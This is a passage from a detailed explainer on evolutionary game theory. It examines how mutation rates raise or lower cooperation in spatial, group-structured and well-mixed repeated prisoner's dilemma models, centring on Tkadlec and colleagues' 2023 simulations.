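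These rates understate u if the students were choosing at random, because a random choice between two options repeats the old one half the time. A switching rate of 25% would mean u = 0.5. For a group of 16, the bound of 1/(N ln N) is about 0.02.

But players can switch between cooperating and defecting without changing strategy. A student using GTFT with q = 0.25, for example, would cooperate in a quarter of the rounds while surrounded by defectors. Traulsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the students who defected among cooperators may have seen a chance to earn more. A choice that doesn't copy a neighbour is not necessarily random either. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compared several ways players might adjust their behaviour, and only reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked for them, reproduced all the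 experimental results considered. Adding random mutations to the models did not change that conclusion.

Later work has not settled the matter. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed an experiment with the same design and number of players, and Tkadlec and colleagues still cited the 2010 measurements in 2023 as evidence that people explore often. The figures are best read as an upper range for how often people explore whole strategies. But even if only a tenth of the defectors' switches were genuine exploration, u would be about 0.05, more than twice the bound for a group of 16 and over twenty times the bound for a population of 100.

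## Neighbourhoods and groups in which mutation harms cooperation (2006–2025)

Most of the models discussed so far let every player meet every other. Many real individuals interact mainly with their neighbours, which can sustain cooperation even among players who never respond to what a partner does. In such populations, mutation usually harms cooperation.

The standard model is a lattice, a grid on which each player interacts with its four neighbours and copies strategies only from them. Because strategies spread locally, cooperators form clusters in which they give most of their help to each other.

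Suppose the players on a lattice play the one-round donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.2, and each gets its average payoff over four neighbours. On a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 0.55. The defector opposite has one and earns 0.25, so cooperators can hold the border. But a defector that arises by mutation inside the cluster has four cooperating neighbours. It earns 1 while each of them earns 0.55, so they tend to copy it.

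### How much clustering mutation removes

In *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs* (2012), Allen, Traulsen and colleagues calculated this effect exactly for players who either always cooperate or always defect. In their main model, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, and those with higher payoffs have a slightly better chance of winning. The newcomer copies the winner's strategy unless it mutates.

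Let h be the probability that two neighbours both inherited their strategy from the same earlier player without any mutation on the way. On a large square lattice, cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run if

$$\frac{b}{c}>\frac{4(1-u)(1-u-h)}{1-u-h-3hu(2-u)}.$$

More mutation lowers h and raises the ratio that cooperators need. Combining this condition with Allen and colleagues' expression for h gives:

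| Mutation rate u | Neighbours with the same strategy | b/c that cooperators need |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 100% | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 83% | 4.04 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 4.3 |
| 0.05 | 71% | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 6.9 |

With b = 1 and c = 0.2, cooperators remain the majority until u is a little above 0.05. The harm looks mild partly because the calculation assumes weak selection, so a defector that appears inside a cluster spreads only slightly faster than it would by chance. Clustering fails to help under some replacement rules. If successful players reproduce first and their offspring then displace a random neighbour, cooperators are not in the majority at any mutation rate, because helping a neighbour increases the risk of being displaced by its offspring.

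*How mutation alters fitness of cooperation in networked evolutionary games* (2017) compared lattices with networks in which a few players, called hubs, have many more neighbours than the rest. Mutation reduced the prospects of cooperators on every network and at every level of cooperation. It did the most harm on lattices when cooperators were common, but on networks with hubs when they were rare, perhaps because a hub with many cooperating neighbours can withstand an occasional mutant defector.

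### Punishers who tolerate a little mutation

Stronger selection can produce a sudden collapse, but the point at which it occurs depends on how well a cluster deals with the first defector. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues studied clusters with some defence in *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010). Each player on their lattice played the public goods game in five overlapping groups of five. Each contribution was 1 and the multiplier was 3.5, so a player saved 0.3 per group by not contributing. The four strategies were to contribute or not, with or without punishing other players who did not contribute.

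Without punishment or mutation, defectors take over at this multiplier. When both the maximum fine and the maximum cost of punishing were 0.6 per group, contributors who punished took over instead. They remained dominant up to a mutation rate of about 0.001. From about 0.01, defectors rose to nearly 100% of the population. At rates near 1, all four strategies became equally common because players were choosing at random.

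The payoffs help explain why the punishers can tolerate some mutation. A lone defector earns 2.9 more than each of its immediate neighbours when it is surrounded by contributors who don't punish, but only 0.2 more when it is surrounded by punishers. Larger fines make a population of punishers even more resistant to mutation, although enough mutation always breaks up the clusters.

Once it does, the fines are too small to deter anyone, because they exceed the 0.3 saved by not contributing only if more than half of the other group members punish. In the well-mixed public goods game described earlier, it was enough for a tenth to punish, which is why a high mutation rate could favour cooperation there.

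Very rare mutation helped punishers on the lattice, however. Helbing and colleagues started some simulations with 60% punishing and 40% non-punishing contributors on a grid of 2.56 million players. Without defectors, the two types earned the same, and their shares hardly changed. At u = 0.000001, only two or three players per round adopted a random strategy, yet the punishers soon took over. Defectors spread through the clusters of non-punishing contributors, and punishers then displaced the defectors. As with phenotypic defectors and reciprocators, a small supply of defectors broke a tie that would otherwise have been left to drift. Mutation sped up the punishers' victory but did not change the final result.

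### Full cooperation that rare mutation destroys

Clusters without such a defence can be far more fragile. Takesue (2025), in *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions*, added a third option to the prisoner's dilemma. A player who chooses the "individual solution" protects only itself, like someone who responds to climate change by moving to a safer place. It gets a fixed payoff σ whatever its partner does. The payoffs to the strategy on the left are:

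| | against a cooperator | against a defector | against an individual solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | S | S |
| Defector | T | 0 | 0 |
| Individual solver | σ | σ | σ |

In one case T was 1.6, S was −0.16, σ was 0.38 and the selection intensity β was 10. Players added up their payoffs from four neighbours. Without mutation, every simulation ended in full cooperation. With mutation, individual solvers took over, both at a mutation rate of u = 10<sup>−4</sup> and at u = 10<sup>−8</sup>. On a grid of a million players, the lower rate produces one mutation every hundred rounds.

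Cooperation wins without mutation because defectors disappear first. A defector with no cooperating neighbours earns 0, while an individual solver always earns 4 × 0.38 = 1.52. Once the defectors have gone, a cooperator on a straight border with the individual solvers earns 3 − 0.16 = 2.84, so its cluster can expand. Mutation brings defectors back, and one that appears inside the cluster earns 6.4 while its cooperating neighbours earn only 2.84. It spreads until its descendants have few cooperators left to exploit, and individual solvers then replace the defectors.

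This result shows how misleading a simulation without mutation can be, but mutation does not always eliminate cooperation. Takesue found that when the temptation to defect was smaller, cooperators could survive at u = 10<sup>−4</sup> and were often the majority. They survived through a continual cycle in which defectors replaced cooperators, individual solvers replaced defectors, and cooperators replaced individual solvers. This cycle was much more robust to mutation than the state in which everyone cooperated, which mutation destroyed.

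Reputation doesn't necessarily protect clusters of cooperators either. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025), frequent mutant defectors broke up the clusters and cooperation collapsed, unless mutation was strongly biased.

### Selection between groups

Groups can have the same effect as clusters if cooperators are concentrated in some of them. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak analysed this in 2006 with a population of m groups, each with at most n members. Members play the donation game within their group, and those who earn more reproduce faster. A group at its maximum size sometimes splits in two, and another group then disappears. Defectors do better than cooperators within a mixed group, but groups with more cooperators grow faster and split more often.

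For weak selection, rare splitting and many large groups, Traulsen and Nowak found that selection helps a lone cooperator take over if

$$\frac{b}{c}>1+\frac{n}{m}.$$

With b = 1 and c = 0.7, a population split into groups of ten would need at least 24 groups to meet the condition. Migration makes the condition stricter. If an average of z players leave each group during its lifetime, the right-hand side becomes 1 + z + n/m. An average of one migrant per group then rules out cooperation at c = 0.7, however many groups there are.

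Rare splitting helps because each group has time to become uniform before it divides. For example, four groups of ten might contain twenty cooperators in all. If the cooperators fill two groups, nobody can exploit them, and those groups grow fastest. If every group has five cooperators, all four grow equally fast, while defectors gain within each of them. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* reports the same pattern in simulations with conflict between groups, where differences between groups raised cooperation and differences within them lowered it. Larger groups and more migration therefore reduced cooperation.

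Traulsen and Nowak's condition describes the fate of a single mutant, so it doesn't give a limit on how much continuing mutation cooperation can withstand. But a mutant defector, like a migrant defector, makes a cooperative group less uniform, and its descendants can take over the group before it splits.

Chance can undo this damage when new groups are small. If 10% of a group's members are mutants, three founders drawn at random have a 73% chance of including none, compared with 4% for thirty founders. *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities* relied on such sampling in its simulations of microbes, where cooperation survived very high mutation rates when the model included migration and a rate of splitting that depended on group size. Infinitely large groups would lack this protection because every new group would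 contain some mutants.

Altruism can also survive mixing between groups. In *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012), even rare altruists will by chance be concentrated in a few groups. If several altruists together produce much more than they would separately, those groups can gain enough to keep altruism in the population.

### Mutation that replaces lost cooperators

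Cooperation can also last even if every group of cooperators eventually fails. In the simulations in *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* (Hermsen, 2021), defectors overran each colony, but altruism persisted because the more altruistic colonies produced new ones more often.

In *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki, 2013), mutation started the new groups. Players moved around a lattice, and several could occupy the same site. Offspring inherited whether to cooperate, how often to move and in which direction, and each trait occasionally mutated.

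Groups of cooperators grew while moving together. Mutant defectors then appeared inside a group, moved in the same direction and exploited it until it collapsed. In one simulation, a group that emerged in generation 931 had almost disappeared by generation 997. By then, another group had formed elsewhere, and it collapsed in the same way.

Ichinose and colleagues ran the model 100 times without mutations between cooperation and defection, and the chases never occurred. In 89 runs the cooperators multiplied past 100,000, the limit at which the simulation stopped, and in the other 11 the entire population died out. Mutation therefore mattered most after defectors had overrun a group, because nothing else could bring cooperators back. But it also created the defectors that destroyed the cooperators, so in most runs the cooperators would have done better without it.

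In *Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity*, Hauert and Doebeli (2021) found that selection can divide a population into players who invest a lot in helping others and players who invest little, so diversity on a lattice need not depend so heavily on random replacement. In one of their games, a player who invests x gives its partner x and loses rx, so r is the cost-to-benefit ratio. When everyone could meet everyone else, investment fell almost to zero. On a lattice where each player has four neighbours, theory predicts full investment if r is below 1/4 and none if it is above, the same threshold that Allen and colleagues' formula gives for very rare mutation.

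At r = 0.3, investment disappeared under moderate selection, but under strong selection, high and low investors coexisted. A mutant that invested slightly more than the residents failed, but one that invested much more could spread. Selection then kept both types in the population.

Mutation still had to produce investors different enough to cross the gap, in one large step or several smaller ones. In Hauert's *Interactive simulations complementing Spatial social dilemmas promote diversity*, very small steps prevented the population from dividing in some versions of a related game. In another version, the population divided even with steps of about a millionth, but more slowly. Variety and cooperation can therefore coexist on a lattice without a high mutation rate to maintain either.

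### Clustering and conditional response

Whether mixing harms cooperation depends on why cooperators receive more help than defectors. Let a<sub>C</sub> be the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and a<sub>D</sub> the same probability for a defector. In the donation game a cooperator earns ba<sub>C</sub> − c on average and a defector earns ba<sub>D</sub>, so the cooperator does better if

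$$a_C-a_D>\frac{c}{b}.$$

When each player either always cooperates or always defects, the left-hand side can be positive only if cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. Mutation and migration mix the two types, which moves the difference towards zero. In a large population with completely random encounters, the difference is zero and cooperators cannot do better than defectors.

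Reciprocators cooperate more often with cooperators than with defectors. Among GTFT players, the difference in probability is their degree of reciprocity, 1 − q, even if encounters are random. With b = 1 and c = 0.2, a mutant defector in a cluster of unconditional cooperators earns 1 per partner, compared with 0.8 for cooperators who have no defecting neighbour. Among GTFT players with q = 0.1, the same mutant earns only 0.1 per partner, while the residents still earn 0.8 with each other. Scattering the reciprocators does not change how they treat a defector, but mutation can still weaken this kind of cooperation by replacing them with players who don't respond to their partners' behaviour.

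## Simulations in which mutation raises cooperation (2023)

Tkadlec and colleagues simulated direct reciprocity in populations where everyone meets everyone. A moderate mutation rate raised cooperation overall, often by a large amount, even though mutation replaces some reciprocators.

### How the simulations worked

Most of the simulations used the infinitely repeated donation game and the full set of reactive strategies. Each mutant adopted a pair (p, q) drawn uniformly at random. In each generation, all players revised their strategies at the same time, using the pairwise comparison process described earlier. The selection intensity was β = 10, which Tkadlec and colleagues regard as intermediate. The formula for the cooperation rate gives the average payoffs exactly, so chance did not affect players' scores.

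They started with random populations, ran the simulations for at least 10<sup>9</sup> updates, and recorded the average cooperation rate. The runs need to be this long because mutations are rare at the lowest rates. At u = 0.0001, a billion revisions by single players include only about 100,000 mutations. The starting population has no lasting effect on the average, because mutation can eventually turn any population into any other.

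Tkadlec and colleagues varied the benefit-to-cost ratio, the mutation rate and the population size, but most populations had 100 or 200 players. Nowak later explained that the simulations were limited to small populations because everyone played everyone. A population of 100 has 4,950 pairs of players, and one of 200 has 19,900. Tkadlec and colleagues also tested a version where only one player revises their strategy at a time, and found similar results.

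### Cooperation when helping is expensive

In the main experiment, Tkadlec and colleagues held the mutation rate fixed and measured cooperation at different values of c/b. Cooperation should decline as c/b rises, since helping becomes less worthwhile. In the rare-mutation limit, cooperation was very low once c/b exceeded 1/2. At u = 0.01, they found substantial cooperation even above 1/2, especially in populations of at least 50.

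The comparison is informative because the game, the strategies and the selection intensity are the same in both cases. Only the mutation rate differs.

Mutants contribute little of the extra cooperation directly. A random reactive strategy cooperates with defectors half the time on average, so if 1% of an otherwise defecting population has just adopted such a strategy, the cooperation rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Most of the increase must therefore come from changes in the other players' strategies.

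With 100 players, the best mutation rates for reactive strategies were between 0.01 and 0.03, or one to three new random strategies per generation. For memory-1 strategies, they were between 0.03 and 0.05. The exact optimum depended on the benefit-to-cost ratio. The rates may be higher for memory-1 strategies because these have four probabilities instead of two, so a random one is less likely to behave in any particular way. A random reactive strategy has a 1 in 100 chance of having both probabilities within 0.1 of TFT's, while a random memory-1 strategy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having all four that close.

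### From constant mutation to almost none

Tkadlec and colleagues also held c/b fixed and varied the mutation rate from 1 down to about 0.0001. Cooperation fell, rose and fell again, forming what they call a valley and a hump. For reactive strategies, the pattern was roughly as follows.

| Mutation rate u | New random strategies in a population of 100 | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 per generation | one half |
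| between 1 and about 0.1 | 10 to 100 per generation | falls towards zero |
| about 0.1 | 10 per generation | jumps to a high level |
| about 0.01 | 1 per generation | highest, near one |
| about 0.0001 | 1 every hundred generations | falls towards zero again |

The positions of the lowest and highest points depended on c/b and on the population size, but the valley and the hump appeared for many combinations of the two.

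Cooperation does not quite reach zero in the valley, because at u = 0.1 a tenth of the players have just adopted a random strategy. Even if everyone else always defects, these players keep the cooperation rate at around 5%.

The hump is asymmetric. As u falls from 1, cooperation rises suddenly at around 0.1 and disappears again only after u has fallen by a further factor of about a thousand. The best rate for cooperation is therefore much closer to the point where mutation overwhelms selection than to the rare-mutation limit. Halving the best rate reduces cooperation much less than raising it tenfold.

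The curve also shows that mutation's effect on cooperation depends on the rate. Raising u from 0.0001 to 0.01 turns a mostly defecting population into a mostly cooperating one, and raising it further to 0.3 can undo the change. Researchers who compared only 0.0001 with 0.3 would find little cooperation at either rate and might conclude that mutation makes no difference.

### Why pure mutation gives exactly one half

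At u = 1, everyone picks a new random strategy in every generation and players never compare payoffs, so neither the cost of cooperation nor the selection intensity matters. Tkadlec and colleagues use a symmetry argument to prove that the average cooperation rate is then exactly one half.

Suppose we swap the names "cooperate" and "defect". A player who used to cooperate with probability p after its partner cooperated now defects with probability p after its partner defects, and so cooperates with probability 1 − p. The strategy (p, q) therefore becomes (1 − q, 1 − p). ALLD becomes ALLC, while TFT stays the same because it still copies the partner's last move.

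This exchange leaves the degree of reciprocity unchanged, because (1 − q) − (1 − p) = p − q. If r and r′ are the two players' degrees of reciprocity, the cooperation rates before and after the exchange therefore add up to

$$\frac{q+rq'}{1-rr'}+\frac{(1-p)+r(1-p')}{1-rr'}=\frac{(1-r)+r(1-r')}{1-rr'}=1.$$

In the earlier example, (1, 0.2) cooperated with (0.8, 0.1) in about 64% of rounds. After the exchange, these two strategies become (0.8, 0) and (0.9, 0.2), and the first cooperates with the second in about 36% of rounds.

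When all reactive strategies are equally likely, every pair of strategies is as likely as its mirror image, in which cooperation and defection are swapped. The cooperation rates of a pair and its mirror image average one half, so the population's average cooperation rate is also one half. The same argument applies to memory-1 strategies, and to deterministic memory-2 strategies if mistakes are equally likely in both directions.

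The result depends on the set of strategies being symmetric. If players can choose only ALLD, ALLC and GTFT with q = 0.1, pure mutation gives a cooperation rate of about 57%, because the set includes GTFT but not its mirror image, (0.9, 0).

The cooperation rate of one half at u = 1 is therefore the product of random behaviour, not a sign that cooperation has evolved. The valley falls well below this level and the hump rises well above it, so both must result from selection acting together with mutation.

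### Which strategies the players used

To see what produced the averages, Tkadlec and colleagues recorded which reactive strategies a population of 100 used at c/b = 0.5. They divided the possible values of p and q into a 25-by-25 grid and measured how often players used the strategies in each cell at mutation rates of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

At all four mutation rates, nearly all players used strategies in one of two narrow regions, and both regions held more players than they would have by chance. One region contained defectors of the form (p, 0), with p between 0 and c/b. The other contained generous reciprocators of the form (1, q), with q between 0 and 1 − c/b. These are the defecting and cooperative equilibria described earlier.

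The mutation rate changed the balance between defectors and generous reciprocators. At u = 0.0001, defectors were the most common, but at u = 0.01, generous reciprocators outnumbered them and cooperation was high. Higher mutation thus made populations spend more of their time at existing cooperative equilibria rather than creating a new kind of cooperative behaviour.

Mutation also did not shift the balance by producing more reciprocators than defectors. At c/b = 0.5, the cooperative and defecting regions each cover half of one edge of the grid, so a random strategy is equally likely to fall in the cells along either one, with a probability of about 2% in each case. At higher costs, mutation produces more defectors than stable reciprocators, yet moderate mutation still raises cooperation. At c/b = 0.7, for example, the defecting region is more than twice as long as the cooperative one, so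 defectors arise more than twice as often.

Players are nearly always in one region or the other, so a typical player does not cooperate about half the time, even when the average cooperation rate is intermediate. Generous reciprocators cooperate with each other nearly all the time, whereas two defectors with the strategy (0.3, 0.01) cooperate in only about 1% of rounds. An average of 60% probably means that the population cooperates most of the time and defects the rest.

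### Players with longer memories

Because reactive strategies exclude win-stay lose-shift and many other rules, Tkadlec and colleagues repeated the simulations with all memory-1 strategies. At u = 0.01 and u = 0.05, cooperation was again substantial at values of c/b above 1/2, especially with 100 players. The valley and the hump also appeared at c/b = 0.7 and c/b = 0.8, the two values for which they traced the whole curve.

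Tkadlec and colleagues then gave players memory-2 strategies. They allowed only the 65,536 deterministic ones, because simulations cannot thoroughly explore all combinations of the sixteen probabilities. Players made the opposite of their intended move with probability 0.001, so that the long-run outcome did not depend on how a game began.

To find the payoffs, they treated a game between two players as moving among sixteen states, one for each combination of the players' last two moves. After each round, the new pair of moves replaces the older pair, so each state can lead to only four states. The share of time the game spends in each state gives both players' cooperation rates and therefore their payoffs.

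The population again had 100 players, with β = 10 and b = 1. Tkadlec and colleagues tested ten costs, from 0.05 to 0.95, at nineteen mutation rates, from about 0.00025 to 1. For each combination they ran 35 simulations of 10<sup>8</sup> generations, 6,650 simulations in all, and averaged cooperation over the second half of each run. Even at the lowest mutation rate, a single run introduced about 2.5 million mutants, so each of the 65,536 strategies appeared about 38 times on average. The lack of cooperation at low mutation rates is therefore unlikely to be due to the right strategy never appearing.

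The results fell into three ranges of cost:

- When cooperation was cheap, most players cooperated at both low and intermediate mutation rates.
- At intermediate costs, they cooperated at intermediate mutation rates but mostly defected when mutation was rare. The valley and the hump appeared again in this range.
- At very high costs, they hardly cooperated at either low or intermediate rates.

This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on one particular set of strategies. Players could not use GTFT in these simulations, because it forgives at random. They could forgive only by following a fixed rule, such as retaliating after two defections but not after one.

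Tkadlec and colleagues write that intermediate mutation rates produce high cooperation even if the benefit-to-cost ratio is "only marginally above one". Their memory-2 simulations with populations of 100 do not support so broad a claim, because cooperation failed at very high costs. This limit may have more to do with population size than with memory, since Nowak later found mostly cooperative populations at c/b = 0.95 with 500 or more players.

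### Why earlier studies missed the effect

Mutation had been part of models of direct reciprocity for decades, and Tkadlec and colleagues explain why nobody had noticed how much it could help cooperation. Many studies left mutation out or used the rare-mutation limit. Some influential early simulations included a positive mutation rate but kept it fixed, so they could not show the effect of changing it.

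A few studies varied the mutation rate and found no benefit to cooperation. According to Tkadlec and colleagues, these studies were about other questions and did not search the parameters systematically. Many of their simulations also used a cost of cooperation low enough for cooperation to evolve even when mutation was rare.

Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, studied pairs of players in two simultaneous donation games. Cooperation cost 1 in each game and gave a benefit of 5 in one and 3 in the other, so c/b was 0.2 and about 0.33. The main simulations had 50 players and used the rare-mutation limit. Donahue and colleagues tried higher mutation rates only to check their conclusions, and found similar results as long as mutation was not too common compared with imitation.

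Low costs do not fully explain why this study showed no benefit from mutation. When players treated the two games separately, they cooperated about 74% of the time in the more valuable game but only about 38% in the other, so cooperation had plenty of room to rise. The check was meant to test whether linking the games helps, and it could do that without showing which mutation rate produces the most cooperation.

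*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) compared games in which players move simultaneously with games in which they take turns. When players made no mistakes, both versions gave nearly the same cooperation rates, and intermediate and high mutation rates reduced cooperation in both. This effect of mutation seems at first to contradict the 2023 results. The 2022 simulations used 100 players and memory-1 strategies, as did some of the 2023 simulations.

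The difference probably lies in the other parameters. Park and colleagues set b = 3, c = 1 and β = 1, so c/b was about 0.33, well below the range in which rare mutation gives almost no cooperation. Selection was also weaker. Only the product of β and the payoff difference affects imitation, so their setting is equivalent to β = 3 in a game with b = 1, compared with β = 10 in the 2023 simulations. Where cooperation is already common under rare mutation, more frequent mutation has less room to increase it and can still disrupt it. Tkadlec and colleagues found their large gains at low benefit-to-cost ratios, where most researchers had not looked because they did not expect cooperation to evolve.

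## Why mutation hurts defectors more than reciprocators

To explain why moderate mutation raises cooperation, Tkadlec and colleagues reduced the strategies to ALLD, GTFT and ALLC. These three are few enough to follow step by step, and they still produce the valley and the hump. With b = 1, c = 0.7, q = 0.1, N = 100 and β = 10, the simulated population changed with the mutation rate as follows.

| Mutation rate u | What the population looked like |
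|---|---|
| 1 | about a third of each strategy |
| about 0.4 | ALLD most common, followed by GTFT |
| about 0.16 | usually either mostly ALLD or mostly GTFT |
| 0.025 to 0.063 | mostly GTFT, with a cooperation rate of about 0.9 |
| 0.004 or less | almost everyone ALLD, almost all the time |

Tkadlec and colleagues attribute the hump to two effects. Mutation keeps adding GTFT players to populations of defectors, which helps GTFT reach the share it needs to spread. It also keeps adding defectors to populations of reciprocators, which stops ALLC from replacing GTFT. The calculations below illustrate both effects with the same numbers and ignore small corrections for finite populations, such as the one for players not playing against themselves.

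### Getting past the invasion barrier

GTFT earns 0.07 less per round than ALLD when the partner defects and 0.2 more when the partner plays GTFT. The two strategies therefore earn the same when GTFT makes up 0.07/0.27, or about 26%, of the population, which is the invasion barrier calculated earlier.

When mutation is rare, GTFT has to spread from a single mutant to 26 players by luck. It almost always dies out first, and the next mutant starts alone. At u = 0.04, mutation adds an average of 1.3 GTFT players per generation and selection removes about a third of those present, so there are usually about four. GTFT then has to grow by luck from four players to 26, while new mutants keep replacing some of the players it loses.

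This shortens the wait by a much larger factor than the increase in the mutation rate. The averages below assume that players revise their strategies one at a time, and that a third of mutants adopt GTFT and the rest adopt ALLD.

| Mutation rate u | New GTFT players per generation | Average wait until 26 are present |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.003 | more than ten million generations |
| 0.004 | 0.13 | about 160,000 generations |
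| 0.04 | 1.3 | about 370 generations |

Between the last two rows, mutation becomes ten times as frequent and the wait becomes more than 400 times shorter.

Stricter reciprocators have a lower barrier, just over 2% at q = 0.01. The three-strategy model fixes q, but when players can adopt any reactive strategy, mutation sometimes produces very strict reciprocators. According to Nowak, defection lasts so long when mutation is rare because such mutants are scarce.

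Reciprocators with different strategies can also help each other past the barrier, because any two players with p = 1 cooperate fully whatever their q. Suppose 2% of a large population plays GTFT with q = 0.01 and everyone else defects. The reciprocators are just below their barrier and earn slightly less than the defectors. If another 1% plays GTFT with q = 0.1, the players with q = 0.01 earn more than the defectors and start to spread. Reciprocators never get this help when each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one arrives.

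### How a few defectors protect reciprocators

Once GTFT has taken over, the danger is drift towards ALLC. Defectors can spread once ALLC exceeds about 22% of the population, the same limit as for TFT in games of ten rounds. Without defectors, only chance keeps ALLC below this level.

A few defectors break the tie between GTFT and ALLC, as phenotypic defectors did in the earlier models. If they make up a share d of the population, GTFT earns dc(1 − q) more than ALLC. At d = 1% this is 0.0063, only about 2% of what two cooperators each earn per round, but small advantages add up over many decisions. As a rough test, selection decides which strategy spreads if the advantage times Nβ is well above 1, and chance decides if it is well below 1. Here the product is about 6, so selection outweighs drift, which is why one defector among 100 players made an ALLC takeover so much less likely in the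 earlier example.

However, ALLC only has to exceed 22% of the population, or at least 23 players out of 100, to do damage.

| Share of defectors | Chance that one ALLC mutant's strategy reaches 23 players |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 23 |
| 1% | 1 in 50 |
| 3% | 1 in 370 |

In a population of 100, one defector gives only modest protection against the spread of ALLC, and three give much more. At u = 0.004, a population of GTFT players contains well under one defector on average, so ALLC can often spread by drift with no defectors present, whereas at u = 0.04 the population contains about three.

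Mutation also adds ALLC players directly, at the same rate as it adds defectors. At u = 0.04, if one ignores chance, selection and mutation balance when about 85% of players use GTFT, 12% ALLC and 3% ALLD. This share of ALLC is about half of what would let defectors spread. The cooperation rate in this mixture is about 94%, slightly above the simulated average of about 90%, which also includes any periods of defection.

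Nowak's later simulations show that this protection depends on population size. He measured how long populations stayed cooperative or defecting when the cost of cooperation was high. A cooperative period began when the average payoff rose above 90% of the maximum and ended when it fell below 70%. A defecting period began when the average payoff fell below 10% and ended when it rose above 30%. More mutation shortened the defecting periods at every population size he tried, as long as it did not overwhelm selection. But with 100 players it also shortened the cooperative periods. Cooperative periods stayed as long or became longer only with 500 or 1,000 players.

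The drift calculation gives a similar contrast. In a population of 1,000, ALLC has to reach 223 players before defectors can spread. If 1% of the population defects, the chance that ALLC grows from a single mutant to 223 players is about one in 20 million, compared with one in 223 without defectors.

In small populations, then, mutation can raise cooperation without making cooperative periods last longer. If defecting periods last 400 generations, cooperative ones need to last only 3,600 for the population to be cooperative 90% of the time. With rare mutation (u = 0.0001), GTFT lasted about 30,000 generations in the earlier example, but this did little for overall cooperation because ALLD then lasted 68 million.

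The tie between GTFT and ALLC can also be broken in ALLC's favor. Toupo and colleagues assumed that TFT players pay a small complexity cost that ALLC players avoid. In the three-strategy example above, 1% of defectors can offset such a cost only if the cost is below 0.0063 per round.

In Toupo and colleagues' model, mutation that only turned TFT into ALLC could produce either a steady mixture with substantial cooperation or the cycles mentioned earlier. But a population that started close enough to ALLD stayed there, and when both the cost and the mutation rate were high, ALLD always won.

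*Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025) describes a similar effect in a model of groups whose members can help others but not themselves. Defectors protect reciprocators, who reward good behaviour, by stopping unconditional cooperators from displacing them. The drawback is that defectors remain a substantial part of the population and become more common as groups get larger.

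### When mutation supplies too many easy targets

Moderate mutation helps GTFT in both ways, but more mutation may not help it further, because mutation also produces ALLC players, and defectors gain far more from them than reciprocators do. As noted earlier, ALLD earns the most in an equal mix of the three strategies, so selection favours defection in that mix.

Let x, y and z be the shares of ALLD, GTFT and ALLC. GTFT's payoff minus ALLD's is then

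$$-0.07\,x+0.2\,y-0.7\,z.$$

One ALLC player therefore cancels the advantage GTFT gets from three and a half GTFT players. Each percentage point of ALLC raises the barrier GTFT faces by about 2.3 points.

In a mostly defecting population, ALLC players soon switch to a better strategy, but mutation keeps producing new ones. They make up about 1% of players at u = 0.04, over 5% at u = 0.16 and about 15% at u = 0.4. The barrier for GTFT rises from 26% without any ALLC players to about 29%, 39% and 60% at these mutation rates.

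This explains the left side of the valley and hump. At u = 0.04, the few extra ALLC players do little to offset the steady supply of GTFT players. At u = 0.4, mutation still supplies many GTFT players, but ALLD remains the most common strategy because it has so many ALLC players to exploit.

### Simulations with ALLC removed

Tkadlec and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the available strategies. With only ALLD and GTFT, at c = 0.6 and N = 100, the cooperation rate moved consistently in one direction as the mutation rate increased.

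The other check replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, which led to high cooperation even when mutation was rare. A lone GTFT player is just as unlikely to take over a population of defectors in this version, so that difficulty alone cannot explain why rare mutation fails to sustain cooperation in the three-strategy model.

Tkadlec and colleagues also varied how often mutation produced each strategy. The valley and the hump remained when half of all mutants adopted ALLD and a quarter adopted each of the others, so the effect does not depend on mutation producing as many reciprocators as defectors.

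These checks show that the pattern requires ALLC, but they do not measure how much of the extra cooperation comes from breaking up defecting populations sooner and how much from slowing the drift towards ALLC. For small populations, Nowak's measurements suggest that shorter periods of defection matter more.

### Variation that players do not pass on

Defectors can make ALLC less profitable without passing on their strategy, as the phenotypic defectors did in Roberts' simulations and earlier models. Tkadlec and colleagues tested whether the same kind of variation could replace mutation in direct reciprocity.

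In their test, players sometimes acted on a random reactive strategy instead of their own. Let v be the probability of this. The random behaviour affected payoffs, but anyone who imitated the player copied the player's own strategy. The expected payoff of strategy S against S′ is then

$$(1-v)^2\,\pi(S,S')+v(1-v)\,\big[\pi(S,\cdot)+\pi(\cdot,S')\big]+v^2\,\frac{1-c}{2},$$

where a dot stands for a random reactive strategy. The last term applies when both players act at random, in which case each cooperates half the time on average.

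When players could choose among all reactive strategies, raising non-inherited variation (v) produced both the valley and the hump, whether inherited mutation was very rare or occurred at a rate of 0.001. But the hump was lower than with inherited mutation, especially at c/b = 0.7. The difference was sharper in the three-strategy model, where non-inherited variation led to high cooperation at c/b = 0.6, but the cooperation rate never exceeded one half at c/b = 0.7 for any v. These three-strategy results came from solving the model numerically for 100 players, so they are not due to chance in a simulation.

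The payoffs suggest why this kind of variation is weaker. At c = 0.7, a player facing a random reactive strategy earns about 0.50 per round with ALLD, 0.12 with GTFT (q = 0.1) and −0.20 with ALLC. Random behaviour therefore gives GTFT an advantage over ALLC, which helps prevent drift, but it gives ALLD a larger advantage over GTFT, which makes defectors harder to displace.

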